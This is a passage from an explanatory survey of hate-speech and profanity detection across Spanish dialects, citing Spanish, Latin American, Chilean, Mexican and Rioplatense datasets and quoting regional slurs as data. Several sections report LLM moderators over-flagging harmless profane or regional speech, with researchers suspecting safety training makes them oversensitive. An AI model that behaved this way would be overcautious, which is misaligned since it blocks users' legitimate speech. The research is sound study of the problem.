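The full collection held almost 3.7 million tweets. If 3 million of them scored in the lowest band and 1% of those were toxic, Perspective would have missed 30,000 toxic tweets, but the sample would contain about two of them. Recall across the whole collection was therefore probably lower than 80%, even at the better threshold.

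### Perspective on ordinary tweets

A random sample avoids this problem. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 20,000 Spanish tweets from everything posted on 21 September 2022 and had three annotators label each one. They were looking for hate speech, so they used Perspective's score for identity attacks. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets roughly the share of hateful tweets in the sample.

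Perspective scored 96% on a set of short Spanish test sentences, 50.9% on existing research datasets, and 34.1% on the random tweets. The best of the other Spanish detectors scored 11.6% on the same tweets. Perspective's result on the test sentences greatly overstated how well it would do on ordinary posts. Template sentences like those of Ghosh and colleagues are similarly tidy, so a word that raises the toxicity score in a template may raise it less in a real tweet full of abbreviations and half-finished thoughts.

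Tonneau and colleagues didn't divide the Spanish tweets by country, but they did take separate samples from four countries where English is the main language on Twitter:

| Country | Perspective's average precision |
|---|---|
| India | 42.9% |
| United States | 12.3% |
| Kenya | 9.1% |
| Nigeria | 8.6% |

Perspective did far better on tweets from India than on tweets from the United States, which is surprising given that it missed the Hindi curse. This is partly because hate speech was more common in the Indian sample, at 1.7% of tweets, which makes a high average precision easier to reach. The task also differed, since about 41% of the Indian hate speech attacked people for their religion, and a tweet can do that in plain English without swearing. Perspective could be bad at detecting Hindi profanity and still rank many of these tweets correctly.

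## Spain and Latin America: training on one, testing on the other

Jigsaw started building Perspective's Spanish model with comments from a Madrid newspaper. How much that matters depends on how well a detector trained on one region's Spanish works on another's. In *Analyzing Zero-Shot transfer Scenarios across Spanish variants for Hate Speech Detection*, Castillo-López, Riabi and Seddah (2023) tested this by training one version of a language model on tweets from Spain and another on tweets from Latin America, then running both on test tweets from each region. The version trained on the other region's tweets always scored 7 to 18 points out of 100 lower than the local one.

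The detectors looked for misogyny and xenophobia, not profanity, so the results are only indirect evidence about regional swearing.

### Two meanings of "Latin America"

For xenophobia, the researchers built a new corpus of 4,000 tweets called HaSCoSVa. They took 2,500 from Spain and 1,500 from within 1,200 km of a point in southern Ecuador. This area includes Ecuador and much of Colombia and Peru, but leaves out Venezuela because the researchers wanted to study hostility towards Venezuelans in nearby countries. The tweets from Spain concern immigrants from Latin America and Africa.

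The researchers found the tweets by searching for 26 general terms about immigration, plus 72 terms for Spain and 18 for Latin America. Most were names of countries and nationalities, or nicknames for them, some offensive. Two annotators labelled each tweet and a third settled the disagreements. They marked 12.9% of the tweets from Spain and 15.4% of those from Latin America as xenophobic.

The first two annotators agreed on 88% of the tweets, but they would have agreed on about 78% by chance because so few tweets were xenophobic. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

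The tweets for the misogyny test came from existing collections. MisoCorpus supplied all 2,486 tweets from Spain and 1,596 of those from Latin America. The other 2,000 Latin American tweets came from DetMis, a set of Mexican tweets that a single annotator labelled. "Latin America" therefore means mostly Mexico in the misogyny test, but Ecuador and its neighbours in the xenophobia test.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers cut the larger regional set to the size of the smaller one. Each region then had 1,392 training tweets and 746 test tweets for misogyny, and 840 training tweets and 450 test tweets for xenophobia.

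### The scores

The model was BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapt to a task with labelled examples. BETO's developers trained it on the Spanish Wikipedia and other Spanish text without labelling the text by country. Spain is probably over-represented in that text, since it supplied 39% of the edits to the Spanish Wikipedia in 2017 but ranks fourth in native Spanish speakers.

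The table gives macro-F1 out of 100, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Topic | Trained on | Tested on Spain | Tested on Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | Spain | 89.6 (± 0.6) | 70.5 (± 0.5) |
| Misogyny | Latin America | 71.4 (± 5.0) | 81.8 (± 0.5) |
| Xenophobia | Spain | 69.6 (± 0.9) | 64.9 (± 1.7) |
| Xenophobia | Latin America | 62.8 (± 5.6) | 73.3 (± 2.7) |

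The fairest comparison tests both models on the same tweets, since one region's tweets may be harder to classify than the other's. On misogyny, the Latin American model scored 18.2 points below the Spanish one on tweets from Spain, and the Spanish model scored 11.3 points below the Latin American one on Latin American tweets. On xenophobia, the model trained on the other region scored 6.8 points lower on tweets from Spain and 8.4 points lower on Latin American tweets.

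The xenophobia figures are less reliable. Each test set had only about 60 or 70 xenophobic tweets, and the Latin American model's score on tweets from Spain varied a lot from run to run. A program that flagged nothing would have scored about 46, so none of these detectors was very good, even on tweets from the region it was trained on.

Castillo-López and colleagues also trained BETO on all their data together, including extra misogyny tweets with no region marked. This model scored 84.9 on misogyny and 73.1 on xenophobia, close to the average of the two local models on their own regions. The comparison isn't strict, because this test used more data and a different mix of tweets, but it gives no sign that mixing regions does much harm. The multilingual version of BERT, trained on the same pooled data, scored 74.4 and 69.6. For misogyny, using multilingual BERT instead of BETO lowered the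 score about as much as training on the wrong region did.

### Words the model had not seen

Unfamiliar vocabulary may be one reason for the losses. The researchers counted how many of the nouns and adjectives in each test set also appeared in the training tweets.

| Test tweets | Found in local training tweets | Found in the other region's | Difference in points | Loss in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
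| Misogyny, Spain | 50.3% | 39.6% | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| Misogyny, Latin America | 47.7% | 38.5% | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Xenophobia, Spain | 45.3% | 36.4% | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| Xenophobia, Latin America | 48.1% | 40.3% | 7.8 | 8.4 |

Even local training data lacked about half the words in the test set, which is normal for such small sets. Training on the other region lowered coverage by a further 8 to 11 points. The loss in macro-F1 varied much more, so the number of missing words can't explain it alone. A few missing insults probably matter more than hundreds of missing place names, although every missing word lowers coverage equally.

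Some of the missing words were insults. *Cerda* ("sow") appeared in the misogyny tweets from Spain, where it is a more common insult, but not in the Latin American ones. *Vieja* ("old woman") appeared only in the Latin American tweets. Mexicans use it for women in general, sometimes with contempt. But *vieja* is also the ordinary feminine form of "old" in Spain, so its absence from the tweets from Spain may reflect how researchers collected them as much as dialect.

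A familiar word can also mislead. Castillo-López and colleagues give the example *Anda a tu casa a fregar*. In Spain *fregar* means "to scrub", so the sentence tells someone to go home and do the dishes, which is sexist if said to a woman. In Ecuador *fregar* can also mean "to annoy" or "to have fun", so an Ecuadorian would probably read it as "go home and have some fun" or "go and annoy your own family". A detector trained on Spanish from Spain could wrongly flag it. The example is invented, and the researchers didn't run it through the models.

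The researchers tested both models on a real tweet that calls a woman *tonta* ("stupid"), a clown and ignorant. The annotated data labels it misogynous. The model trained on data from Spain gave it a misogyny score of 0.999, and the Latin American model gave it 0.018. The researchers then used SHAP, a method that estimates how far each word pushes a model's score up or down. *Tonta* pushed the Spanish model strongly towards "misogynous" and the Latin American model very slightly away from it.

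Castillo-López and colleagues attribute this to *tonta* being much more aggressive in Spain than in Latin America. That is plausible, but one tweet can't establish it. The word may have been too rare in the Latin American training tweets for the model to learn from it, or the annotators may have treated it as an ordinary insult rather than as misogyny. Counting the training tweets that contain *tonta* in each region, and the share labelled misogynous, would help to separate these explanations. If the word is milder in Latin America, the tweet's single label is also questionable, since a woman in Quito might take it differently from one in Madrid.

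### Dialect or dataset?

The researchers counted the errors each model made on text from the other region, apparently for one run of each model, and found many false alarms as well as missed abuse. Unfamiliar insults would mainly cause a model to miss abuse, so they don't seem to explain the whole gap.

| Misogyny test | Model | Abuse missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Trained on Spain | 37 | 38 |
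| Spain | Trained on Latin America | 131 | 108 |
| Latin America | Trained on Latin America | 54 | 68 |
| Latin America | Trained on Spain | 93 | 117 |

Changing the training region added 252 errors across the two tests, and 119 of them (47%) were false alarms. Some of these false alarms may also come from dialect, as with *fregar*, but a list of local insults wouldn't prevent them.

The Latin American model made fewer errors than the Spanish one in detecting xenophobic tweets from Spain (47 versus 58). It missed more xenophobic tweets (34 versus 27) but raised fewer false alarms (13 versus 31), so a moderator with little time to review flagged posts might have preferred it.

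The regional datasets also differ in much more than dialect. More than half of the Latin American misogyny tweets came from DetMis, which had its own search terms and annotator. A model trained on MisoCorpus would probably lose some accuracy on DetMis even if both came from Mexico City. Training on MisoCorpus's tweets from Spain and testing only on its Latin American tweets would have removed this problem, but the test set would have been smaller.

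For xenophobia, the same annotators labelled the tweets from both regions, but the tweets target different groups. A model trained on tweets about Africans in Spain learns little about how Peruvians insult Venezuelans, so it could fail on the Peruvian tweets even if they contained no unfamiliar regionalisms. The researchers also used different search terms for each region, based on the nationalities and nicknames relevant there.

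The two sets also differed in their share of misogynous tweets (52% for Spain and 62% for Latin America), but that probably isn't the main cause. A model trained where abuse is common would normally flag too much elsewhere, yet the Latin American model had more misses than false alarms on the tweets from Spain.

All the HaSCoSVa annotators came from Latin America, so they may have missed insults specific to Spain. The researchers added notes on confusing expressions from Spain to the guidelines, and the annotator who settled disagreements had lived there for a long time. But that annotator saw only the tweets on which the first two disagreed or were both unsure, so any insult they both overlooked stayed in the data as harmless.

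Those labels are now used more widely. In *Bridging Gaps in Hate Speech Detection*, Piot, Pichel Campos and Parapar (2025) combined ten datasets into a collection of 82,233 texts in European Spanish, including the 2,500 HaSCoSVa tweets from Spain. They warn that developers often merge language varieties in training, which can make detectors worse on a particular variety. They chose the HaSCoSVa tweets by region, but the labels still come from the original annotators.

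The study gives good evidence that a hate speech detector needs testing on text from the region where people will use it. Its evidence on how much of the loss comes from regional words is weaker, and it can't show how much comes from swearing.

### From four countries to fifteen others

The HOMO-LAT competition removed some of these differences by taking all its texts from Reddit and using one list of search terms. It extended two earlier competitions on Mexican tweets to 19 Latin American countries (Bel-Enguix, Gómez-Adorno and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of HOMO-LAT at IberLEF 2025*). Teams trained their systems on posts from Mexico, Colombia, Chile and Argentina. One track tested them on new posts from those four countries, and the other on posts from the remaining 15, including Cuba and Uruguay.

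Each post contained a term such as *gay*, *trans*, *lesbiana* or *travesti*, and the teams' systems had to decide whether the post was positive, negative or neutral towards it. This is a different task from detecting profanity, or even hate speech in general. One post, for example, contains no swearing but says that a gay person who moves to the Middle East and meets people through an app isn't very bright. A post could also be full of swearing and still support gay people.

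*Overview of IberLEF 2025* (González-Barba, Chiruzzo and Jiménez-Zafra, 2025) reports that 30 teams registered and seven submitted valid results. The winners describe their method in *PLD at HOMO-LAT 2025* (Olivert-Iserte, Caballero-García-Alcaide and Guijarro-Martínez, 2025). They translated every post into English with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For one entry, they used the same model to label each post, giving it similar labelled posts as examples. For others, they trained a model originally built for English tweets.

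Other teams kept the text in Spanish. Toapanta-Bernabé, García-Cumbreras and colleagues (2025), in *SINAI-UGPLN at HOMO-LAT 2025*, used RoBERTuito, a model trained on Spanish tweets, and gave it a flag showing whether each post contained a word from a list of slurs. Ruiz, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *INFOTEC-NLP at HOMO-LAT 2025*, used their own model, trained on 600 million Latin American tweets, each tagged with its country. Macias, Soto and colleagues (2025), in *CogniCIC at HOMO-LAT 2025*, used BETO.

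| Team | Macro-F1, four training countries | Macro-F1, fifteen other countries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivert-Iserte and colleagues (best entry on each) | 0.530 | 0.509 | −0.021 |
| Toapanta-Bernabé and colleagues | 0.526 | 0.480 | −0.046 |
| Ruiz and colleagues | 0.514 | 0.464 | −0.050 |
| Macias and colleagues | 0.436 | 0.439 | +0.003 |

Most of these losses are much smaller than those in the tests between Spain and Latin America. Macias and colleagues' scores did not fall on the new countries, although they write that performance fell by more than ten points and attribute this to local expressions. Another team's score did fall by about ten points, from 0.466 to 0.362.

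Comparing the two tracks can't show exactly how much the change of country lowered performance. The competition had no training posts from the fifteen countries, so nobody could check how well a model trained on local posts would have done there. If posts from Peru or Cuba were easier to classify, the true drop would be larger than the drop in the table.

The scores were low even in familiar countries, partly because positive posts were rare. They made up 11% of the training data, and the two simple classifiers that Olivert-Iserte and colleagues tried first found none of the 127 in their test. A system that handles hostile posts well can still get a low macro-F1 by missing positive ones. Toapanta-Bernabé and colleagues' accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 60.1% on the new countries, so much of their loss in macro-F1 probably came from the less common categories.

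### Translation, country tags and a slur list

All five entries from Olivert-Iserte and colleagues beat every other team on the fifteen new countries. They credit translation, which gives many regional expressions the same English wording. They may be right, but they didn't test the same system on untranslated posts, so some of the lead could come from the English model or the extra paraphrases they trained on. Translation also suits this task unusually well, because *gay*, *trans* and *lesbiana*, unlike *concha*, have obvious English equivalents.

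Country tags brought a smaller gain. On the development data, which came from the four training countries, the model that Ruiz and colleagues built scored 0.464 and BETO scored 0.449. The tags may not explain the whole gain, since the model had also been trained on far more informal Latin American text. It had tags for nearly all the new countries, but the labelled posts came from only the four training countries, so it had no examples of how a tag for Peru should affect its output. It could also process only the first 128 word fragments of a post, and many Reddit posts are longer.

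The slur list is the most direct test of a lexicon here. Toapanta-Bernabé and colleagues combined an academic list of offensive language with community glossaries of reclaimed terms, and removed ambiguous and rare words. That clean-up probably also removed many regionalisms. The model received only a yes or no for each post, along with the country code. They tried this with three Spanish models on the development data:

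| Model | Without slur flag and country | With both |
|---|---|---|
| BETO | 0.428 | 0.450 |
| MarIA | 0.418 | 0.456 |
| RoBERTuito | 0.462 | 0.460 |

BETO and MarIA, which were trained mostly on more formal text, improved by 2 and 4 points. RoBERTuito, which was trained on hundreds of millions of tweets, didn't improve. In a separate comparison, the team reports that removing the slur flag from its full RoBERTuito system lowered the score by 1.5 points, but the model without any additions had scored slightly higher than the full system. A general slur list seems to help most when the model was trained on little slang.

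## Chile: swearing with and without intent to insult

Chileans often use offensive words without meaning to offend anyone, so a slur flag shows only that a message contains such a word. *Multilingual Resources for Offensive Language Detection* (Arango, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) gives two tweets that a word list would have to treat alike, because both contain the curse *concha de su madre*, which the paper translates as "motherfucker". In one, the writer swears to emphasize how much they miss a football stadium. In the other, the writer aims the curse at a referee.

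### Labelling the intent

Arango and colleagues asked seven Chilean students for search terms and received 132. Some were offensive, and others were neutral words for controversial subjects, such as *haitianos* and *lesbianas*. A search for these terms in tweets from Chile returned about 61,000 results. The researchers sampled 10,000 of them, keeping each term's share the same, and the final dataset has 9,834 tweets.

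Three Chilean annotators practised on the same tweets until they agreed more than 90% of the time and their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, exceeded 0.7 for every label. They then divided the dataset between them, so each tweet's labels come from one person. A tweet can have several labels.

| Label | Tweets | Share | Alpha in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult or name-calling | 4,036 | 41.0% | 0.86 |
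| Profanity meant to offend | 2,668 | 27.1% | 0.72 |
| Profanity not meant to offend | 1,358 | 13.8% | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 633 | 6.4% | 0.74 |

The insult label covers offensive words that aren't profane, such as *flaite*, a Chilean term of contempt for people seen as marginal or uneducated.

Few datasets label profanity by intent, and these labels can be used to estimate how many false alarms a pure profanity detector would raise. If no tweet has both profanity labels, 4,026 tweets contain profanity, and a third of those were not meant to offend. A program that flagged every tweet containing profanity as abuse would have a precision of 66%. The share of profane tweets not meant to offend could be higher or lower in ordinary Chilean tweets, because the students' search terms favoured offensive language and divisive topics.

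### *Weón* among friends

The best-known Chilean case is *huevón*, which people usually write as *weón* or *wn* online. It originally meant a man with large testicles, and then a stupid person. Rojas (2012), in *Huevón como marcador del discurso en el español de Chile*, describes how it then came to mean simply "person", and finally became a word speakers add to a sentence to hold the listener's attention. Chileans still use it in all three later ways. In one of his newspaper examples, a woman shouts that there is a *huevón* in the bedroom, meaning a strange man. In another, a hooded man tells his companion *Corre, huevón* ("Run, man").

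Helincks (2015) collected more than 33 hours of everyday talk in Iquique, in northern Chile, for *La forma de tratamiento nominal huevón en Iquique (Chile)*. In the recordings, speakers address someone as *huevón* 668 times.

| Use of *huevón* | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Holding attention or strengthening a bond | 498 | 74.6% |
| The same, but in a negative remark | 114 | 17.1% |
| "Man", "mate" | 40 | 6.0% |
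| "Fool" | 10 | 1.5% |
| Rebuke for someone's behaviour | 6 | 0.9% |

Listeners reacted badly in only 12% of cases. Even the 16 direct insults in the last two rows drew just five bad reactions.

Use of *huevón* depended heavily on who was present. Men accounted for 574 of the 668 uses, and they were mostly speaking to other men. A 20-year-old man said it 46 times in an 18-minute conversation with his cousin and the cousin's girlfriend, but not once in the five minutes when the cousin was out of the room. Board members of a pensioners' organisation hardly used the word in their meeting but used it freely over tea afterwards. Helincks judges one friendly use to be rude, in which a customer, probably drunk, said it to an older shop assistant who was refusing him credit.

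Hostile uses of *weón* are probably more common on Twitter than in these recordings, where most of the speakers who used it were friends or relatives. Helincks also counted only cases where the speaker used it to address the listener, which leaves out insults about people who weren't there. But in a group chat similar to these conversations, a classifier that treats *weón* as an insult would be wrong about most of the messages that contain it.

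### Word matching and a simple trained model

Arango and colleagues compared three ways of finding offensive tweets in their dataset. The first guessed at random. The second flagged every tweet that contained one of the students' offensive search terms. The third was a simple classifier that converted each word into numbers, averaged them over the tweet and learned from the labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

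| Method | Insult | Profanity | Hate speech | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.7 | 45.9 | 49.3 | 48.6 |
| Flag any offensive search term | 58.8 | 51.8 | 47.9 | 51.6 |
| Simple trained classifier | 66.3 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 66.0 |

These are probably macro-F1 scores, since random guessing could not reach 49 on hate speech alone when only 6% of the tweets are hateful.

Word matching beat guessing by only six points on profanity and did slightly worse than guessing on hate speech. The low profanity score suggests a poor word list more than any difficulty with intent, because the researchers merged the two profanity labels for this test. A tweet counted as profane whatever the writer meant, so a complete list of swear words should have scored close to 100. The students had chosen terms for finding offensive tweets, and such a list can easily leave out common swear words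 and include insults that aren't profane.

The trained classifier could learn swear words and spellings from the labelled tweets that weren't on the list, which probably explains much of its 18-point lead. It may also have learned from the surrounding words, but averaging discards their order, so it had little chance of identifying whom a curse was aimed at.

The test set was also unusual, because every tweet in it matched one of the 132 terms. A random sample would include many harmless tweets that match none of the terms, which the list would correctly ignore. It would also include profane tweets whose swear words none of the students thought of.

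Arango and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier could separate the stadium tweet from the referee tweet, but their labels would allow it. A researcher could train a model on the 4,026 profane tweets alone to predict which ones the annotators considered offensive in intent.

### Spanish labels from elsewhere

The researchers also tried three published methods for training a detector on one dataset and using it on another. Besides the Chilean tweets, they used the Spanish and English parts of HatEval, a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the three methods. The last column is the chance that the detector scores a random positive tweet above a random negative one. Guessing would give 50%.

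| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval Spanish | Chilean | 41.3–46.7 | 46.6–53.0% |
| HatEval English | Chilean | 38.2–49.2 | 48.2–60.9% |
| Chilean | HatEval Spanish | 50.0–56.7 | 51.2–64.2% |
| HatEval English | HatEval Spanish | 48.4–64.6 | 50.8–73.1% |

Detectors trained on HatEval's Spanish tweets were close to useless on Chilean ones, and those trained on Chilean tweets also did poorly on HatEval's. Arango and colleagues attribute these results to differences between the two varieties of Spanish and between the groups that people attack. For instance, their dataset includes abuse of the Mapuche, an indigenous people of Chile and Argentina.

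The results for detectors trained on English suggest that vocabulary was not the main problem. The best English-trained detector ranked Chilean tweets better than any Spanish-trained one did. On HatEval's Spanish tweets, the best detector trained on English also beat the best one trained on Chilean Spanish. HatEval's English and Spanish halves share definitions and target groups, which seems to have helped more than sharing a language.

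The Chilean dataset defines hate speech more broadly, as stereotypical language that offends minorities, including sexual and racial ones. Arango and colleagues don't specify which of its labels they used in this test. The regional contrast is also unclear, because they describe HatEval's Spanish tweets as coming from Spain but found that most had no location and some came from Mexico. Castillo-López and colleagues provide better evidence about language variety, because they kept the topic the same in their tests between Spain and Latin America.

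### Exclamations mistaken for misogyny

A model that has learned about swearing only from other languages can also do poorly on HatEval's Spanish tweets. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained multilingual BERT on English tweets and tested it on Spanish ones. For hate speech against immigrants, English training worked as well as Spanish training, with macro-F1 scores of 0.633 and 0.630. For hate speech against women, the score was 0.546 with English training and 0.839 with Spanish.

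Nozza traces the difference to *puta* ("whore"), which Spanish speakers also shout in surprise or annoyance. The word appears in 627 of the 799 Spanish test tweets about women, partly because the dataset's creators searched for such keywords. A model trained without Spanish labels classified 58% of those 627 tweets correctly, compared with 82% for a model trained on Spanish.

The phrase *hijo de puta* ("son of a bitch") appears in 64 tweets, of which the annotators considered 57 not misogynous. The model without Spanish labels was right on 62% of them. It made about 24 errors, at least 17 of them false alarms, since only seven of the tweets were misogynous. The Spanish-trained model was right on 90%, but a rule that never flagged the phrase would have been right on 89%. The Spanish-trained model may have learned only that the phrase is usually not misogynous.

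A model trained on English and Italian scored 0.603 on the Spanish tweets about women. Adding 1% of the Spanish training set, about 29 tweets, raised the average score to 0.702.

Another of Nozza's checks supports her explanation less strongly, at least for Spanish. When she removed the taboo expressions from the training data, a model trained on Spanish and tested on Italian improved from 0.337 to 0.627, but one trained on Italian and tested on Spanish only improved from 0.463 to 0.479. Exclamations seem to account for most of the problem in Italian but a smaller part of it in Spanish.

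### Do language models still treat swearing as hate?

Large language models have processed far more informal text than these classifiers, so they should be better at recognising a harmless curse. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Qwen 3, and Gemma 3 12B), along with Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model. The models judged whether each text was hateful, and the researchers sorted the texts by whether they contained profanity.

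The figures below come from a collection of texts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans, with none in Spanish. They show the range across models and prompts when the researchers gave the models no worked examples.

| Text | Models' accuracy | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with profanity | 73–96% | 95% |
| Hateful, without profanity | 53–77% | 92% |
| Harmless, with profanity | 77–92% | 86% |
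| Harmless, without profanity | 96–98% | 96% |

The models wrongly flagged 8% to 23% of harmless texts with profanity, compared with 2% to 4% of those without it. Part of this difference comes from the texts themselves, because the human annotators also agreed less often about harmless profanity. The models also missed more hate speech when it contained no swearing. Perspective wrongly flagged only 5% of the harmless profane texts, but it flagged few texts of any kind. It detected 60% of the hateful texts with profanity and 13% of those without.

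A second experiment, on English test sentences, isolates the effect of the swear word. Every model became much more likely to call a harmless sentence hateful when Ye and colleagues added a general swear word to the end. Accuracy rose sharply when they masked the swear word in harmless sentences such as "The fucking train is late again".

Asking a model to reason before answering gave mixed results. On harmless profanity, Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 83% to 89%, while Llama 3.1's fell from 92% to 83%. The prompt may have contributed to the fall, because it instructed the models to check for profanity before deciding about hate. Ye and colleagues recommend specialised training like Llama Guard 3's, since that model performed best on the altered English sentences. But it correctly classified only 77% of the harmless profane texts in the other three languages, as low as any model tested.

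Larger commercial models make fewer of these mistakes. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models harmless English comments, and all eleven wrongly flagged a higher share of those with offensive terms than of those without. The commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had lower error rates than the open ones. About half of GPT-4o's false alarms contained no offensive term, so swearing was only part of the problem. But comments with such terms made up less than a quarter of each dataset, so they were still overrepresented among its false alarms.

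A test on a related problem suggests that explaining local usage in the prompt, for example that Chilean friends call each other *weón*, may not be enough to prevent these errors. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems on 300 English posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use with pride or affection. None of the eight reliably agreed with annotators from those groups. Adding definitions of friendly and hostile use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

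*Weón* might be easier to classify, since most Chileans use it and a model doesn't need to infer whether the writer belongs to a particular minority. The models in all three studies are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would handle a Chilean group chat.

### Offensive or hateful in Mexican videos

The Mexican word *güey* or *wey*, from *buey* ("ox"), is a close equivalent of *weón*. It used to mean "idiot", but friends now use it much like "dude". It is one of the most typical words in the offensive clips of *MexHat*, Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante's (2026) collection of Mexican YouTube videos.

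The collection has 1,378 clips of up to a minute, many from stand-up comedy, opinion videos and soap operas. Annotators marked 640 as having no negative content, 536 as offensive and 202 as hate speech. They followed the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which requires an attack on people for who they are. Offensive clips contain vulgar, violent or otherwise harmful material with no explicit target group.

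The *MexHat* division depends on the target, whereas the Chilean profanity labels depend on intent. Under the *MexHat* rules, a clip of someone cursing a referee and one of someone cursing out of love for a stadium could both count as offensive. A detector trained on the *MexHat* labels could learn to tell swearing from hate speech, but not friendly swearing from hostile.

Two annotators watched each clip. They disagreed on 34% of the clips, most often over whether a clip was offensive or harmless. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante gave every disputed clip the more serious of its two labels, so that the rarer categories would have enough examples. If one annotator heard banter between friends and the other heard abuse, the clip was labelled offensive. A model trained on these labels will tend to flag banter too.

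The first detectors trained on the collection did poorly. The best one used both the transcript and the audio and reached a macro-F1 of 0.423. Its F1 was 0.616 for offensive clips but only 0.049 for hate speech, which had 116 training examples.

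## Argentina and Uruguay: regional slurs and language models

In Spain, *trola* means a lie or a fib, according to SpanishDict. In Argentina and Uruguay it is an insult for a woman, roughly "whore", and the masculine *trolo* is a slur for a gay man. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish*, Pérez, Miguel and Cotik (2025) tested whether language models could detect hate speech in Rioplatense, the variety of Spanish that these two countries share. The models wrongly flagged many messages as hate speech, but regionalisms don't seem to have been their main difficulty. Their average F1 score was higher on messages with regionalisms than on messages without them, though part of that difference comes from how F1 is calculated.

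### Lunfardo

*Trola* belongs to lunfardo, a slang that arose in the cities of the River Plate around 1870. Many of its words came from immigrants, such as *laburar* ("to work"), from the Italian *lavorare*. Pérez, Miguel and Cotik put the vocabulary at about 6,000 words, of which the RAE's dictionary includes only about 300.

Lunfardo began as the speech of the poor. Conde (2018), in *El lunfardo y el español de la Argentina*, writes that Argentines of all classes and ages now use it, and that it has spread to Uruguay, Paraguay, Chile and Bolivia. One morning in 2014, he listened to half an hour of a radio programme relayed across Argentina and wrote down the lunfardo he heard, including *trola*, *morfar* ("to eat") and *garpar* ("to pay").

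*Garpar* is *pagar* with its syllables swapped, a common way of making slang in Buenos Aires. The same swap turns *verga* ("cock") into *gaver*, and *negros* into *grones*, a racist term. A classifier that has learned the ordinary word can still miss the reversed one, because it splits the two into different fragments.

Conde distinguishes lunfardo from ordinary local vocabulary. An Argentine who says *frutilla* for "strawberry", where a Spaniard says *fresa*, is using the normal local word. Someone who says *laburar* for "to work" knows the standard *trabajar* but chooses the slang for its connotation, which may be anger, mockery or closeness. The same word can have very different connotations. *Atorrante* can mean a shameless layabout or a lovable rogue, and the feminine *atorranta* can also mean a prostitute.

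### Replies to the news

The test messages came from an earlier dataset, described in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (Pérez, Luque and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected replies to tweets from five Argentine news outlets in the year from March 2020. They kept stories that mentioned the pandemic and had at least two replies containing an expression from a list of likely abuse, such as *trolo*, *villeros* ("slum dwellers") or *aborteras* (a hostile word for abortion campaigners). They then took 50 replies at random from each story, whether or not they contained a listed expression.

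Six native speakers of Rioplatense labelled the replies with the news story in view. Two read each reply, and a third read those that either had marked as hateful. If the first two both missed a slur, it stayed in the data as harmless. The majority labelled 8,715 of the 56,869 replies (15%) as hateful. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58, so the annotators often disagreed.

The annotators labelled only hate speech, so calling a goalkeeper a *pelotudo* ("asshole") would not count. A program that flagged every swear word would do badly on this data.

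Pérez, Luque and colleagues also used the dataset to measure directly how much local text helps. They took BETO, the Spanish model from the tests between Spain and Latin America, and continued its general training on about five million unlabelled replies to the same outlets before training it on the labelled replies as usual. The extra training raised its F1 on hateful replies from 61.8 to 65.5. Including the outlet's tweet as well raised F1 to 69.7, while adding the whole article gave only 68.1.

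Giving the classifier the original tweet helps with replies that make little sense alone. One reply, "The corona is female", responded to a report that men made up 70% of Argentina's cases. Without the report, the classifier labeled the reply an attack on LGBTI people. Part of the gain comes from the test's design, though, because the annotators had also read the stories.

### BETO against three language models

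Pérez, Miguel and Cotik used 5,670 of these replies as a test set and looked for four kinds of hate: racism (230 replies), hatred of women (131), hatred of LGBTI people (88) and hatred of the poor (76). In all, 479 replies were hateful, some in more than one of these ways.

BETO had the extra local training and learned from 36,420 labelled replies. The language models, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Aya, had only a prompt that defined hate speech, named the four targets, identified the tweets as Rioplatense Spanish from Argentina, and gave twelve worked examples. The models had to reason step by step before answering.

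The scores are averages across categories. The last column is a rough calculation from the precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per 100 hateful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO | 72.9 | 56.3 | 63.5 | about 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | 61.2 | 47.8 | about 95 |
| Mixtral | 25.1 | 83.8 | 38.6 | about 250 |
| Aya | 11.9 | 93.0 | 21.2 | about 690 |

Mixtral missed far less hate speech than BETO but raised about twelve times as many false alarms. The researchers suspect that safety training made the language models oversensitive. They also point out that a single majority label may be a poor standard for judging the models where annotators disagreed.

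GPT-3.5 did beat BETO on hatred of LGBTI people, with an F1 of 49.9 against 45.7. These attacks often contain no slur. When an outlet reported the murder of a trans woman, one user replied with a joke that the autopsy shouldn't mention a prostate. BETO missed it, but GPT-3.5 and Mixtral caught it. The lead is uncertain because the margins of error (4.4 and 5.1 points) overlap. The paper also reports a very small p-value, but that probably comes from comparing many resamples of the same replies. Resampling can't make up for having only 88 hateful replies.

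### Higher scores with regionalisms

To test how well the models handled local words, the researchers took a list of terms from a crowd-sourced dictionary of Argentine Spanish and marked every test message that contained one. They then calculated F1 separately for messages with and without these terms.

| Target of the hate | BETO, without | BETO, with | GPT-3.5, without | GPT-3.5, with | Mixtral, without | Mixtral, with |
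|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poor | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
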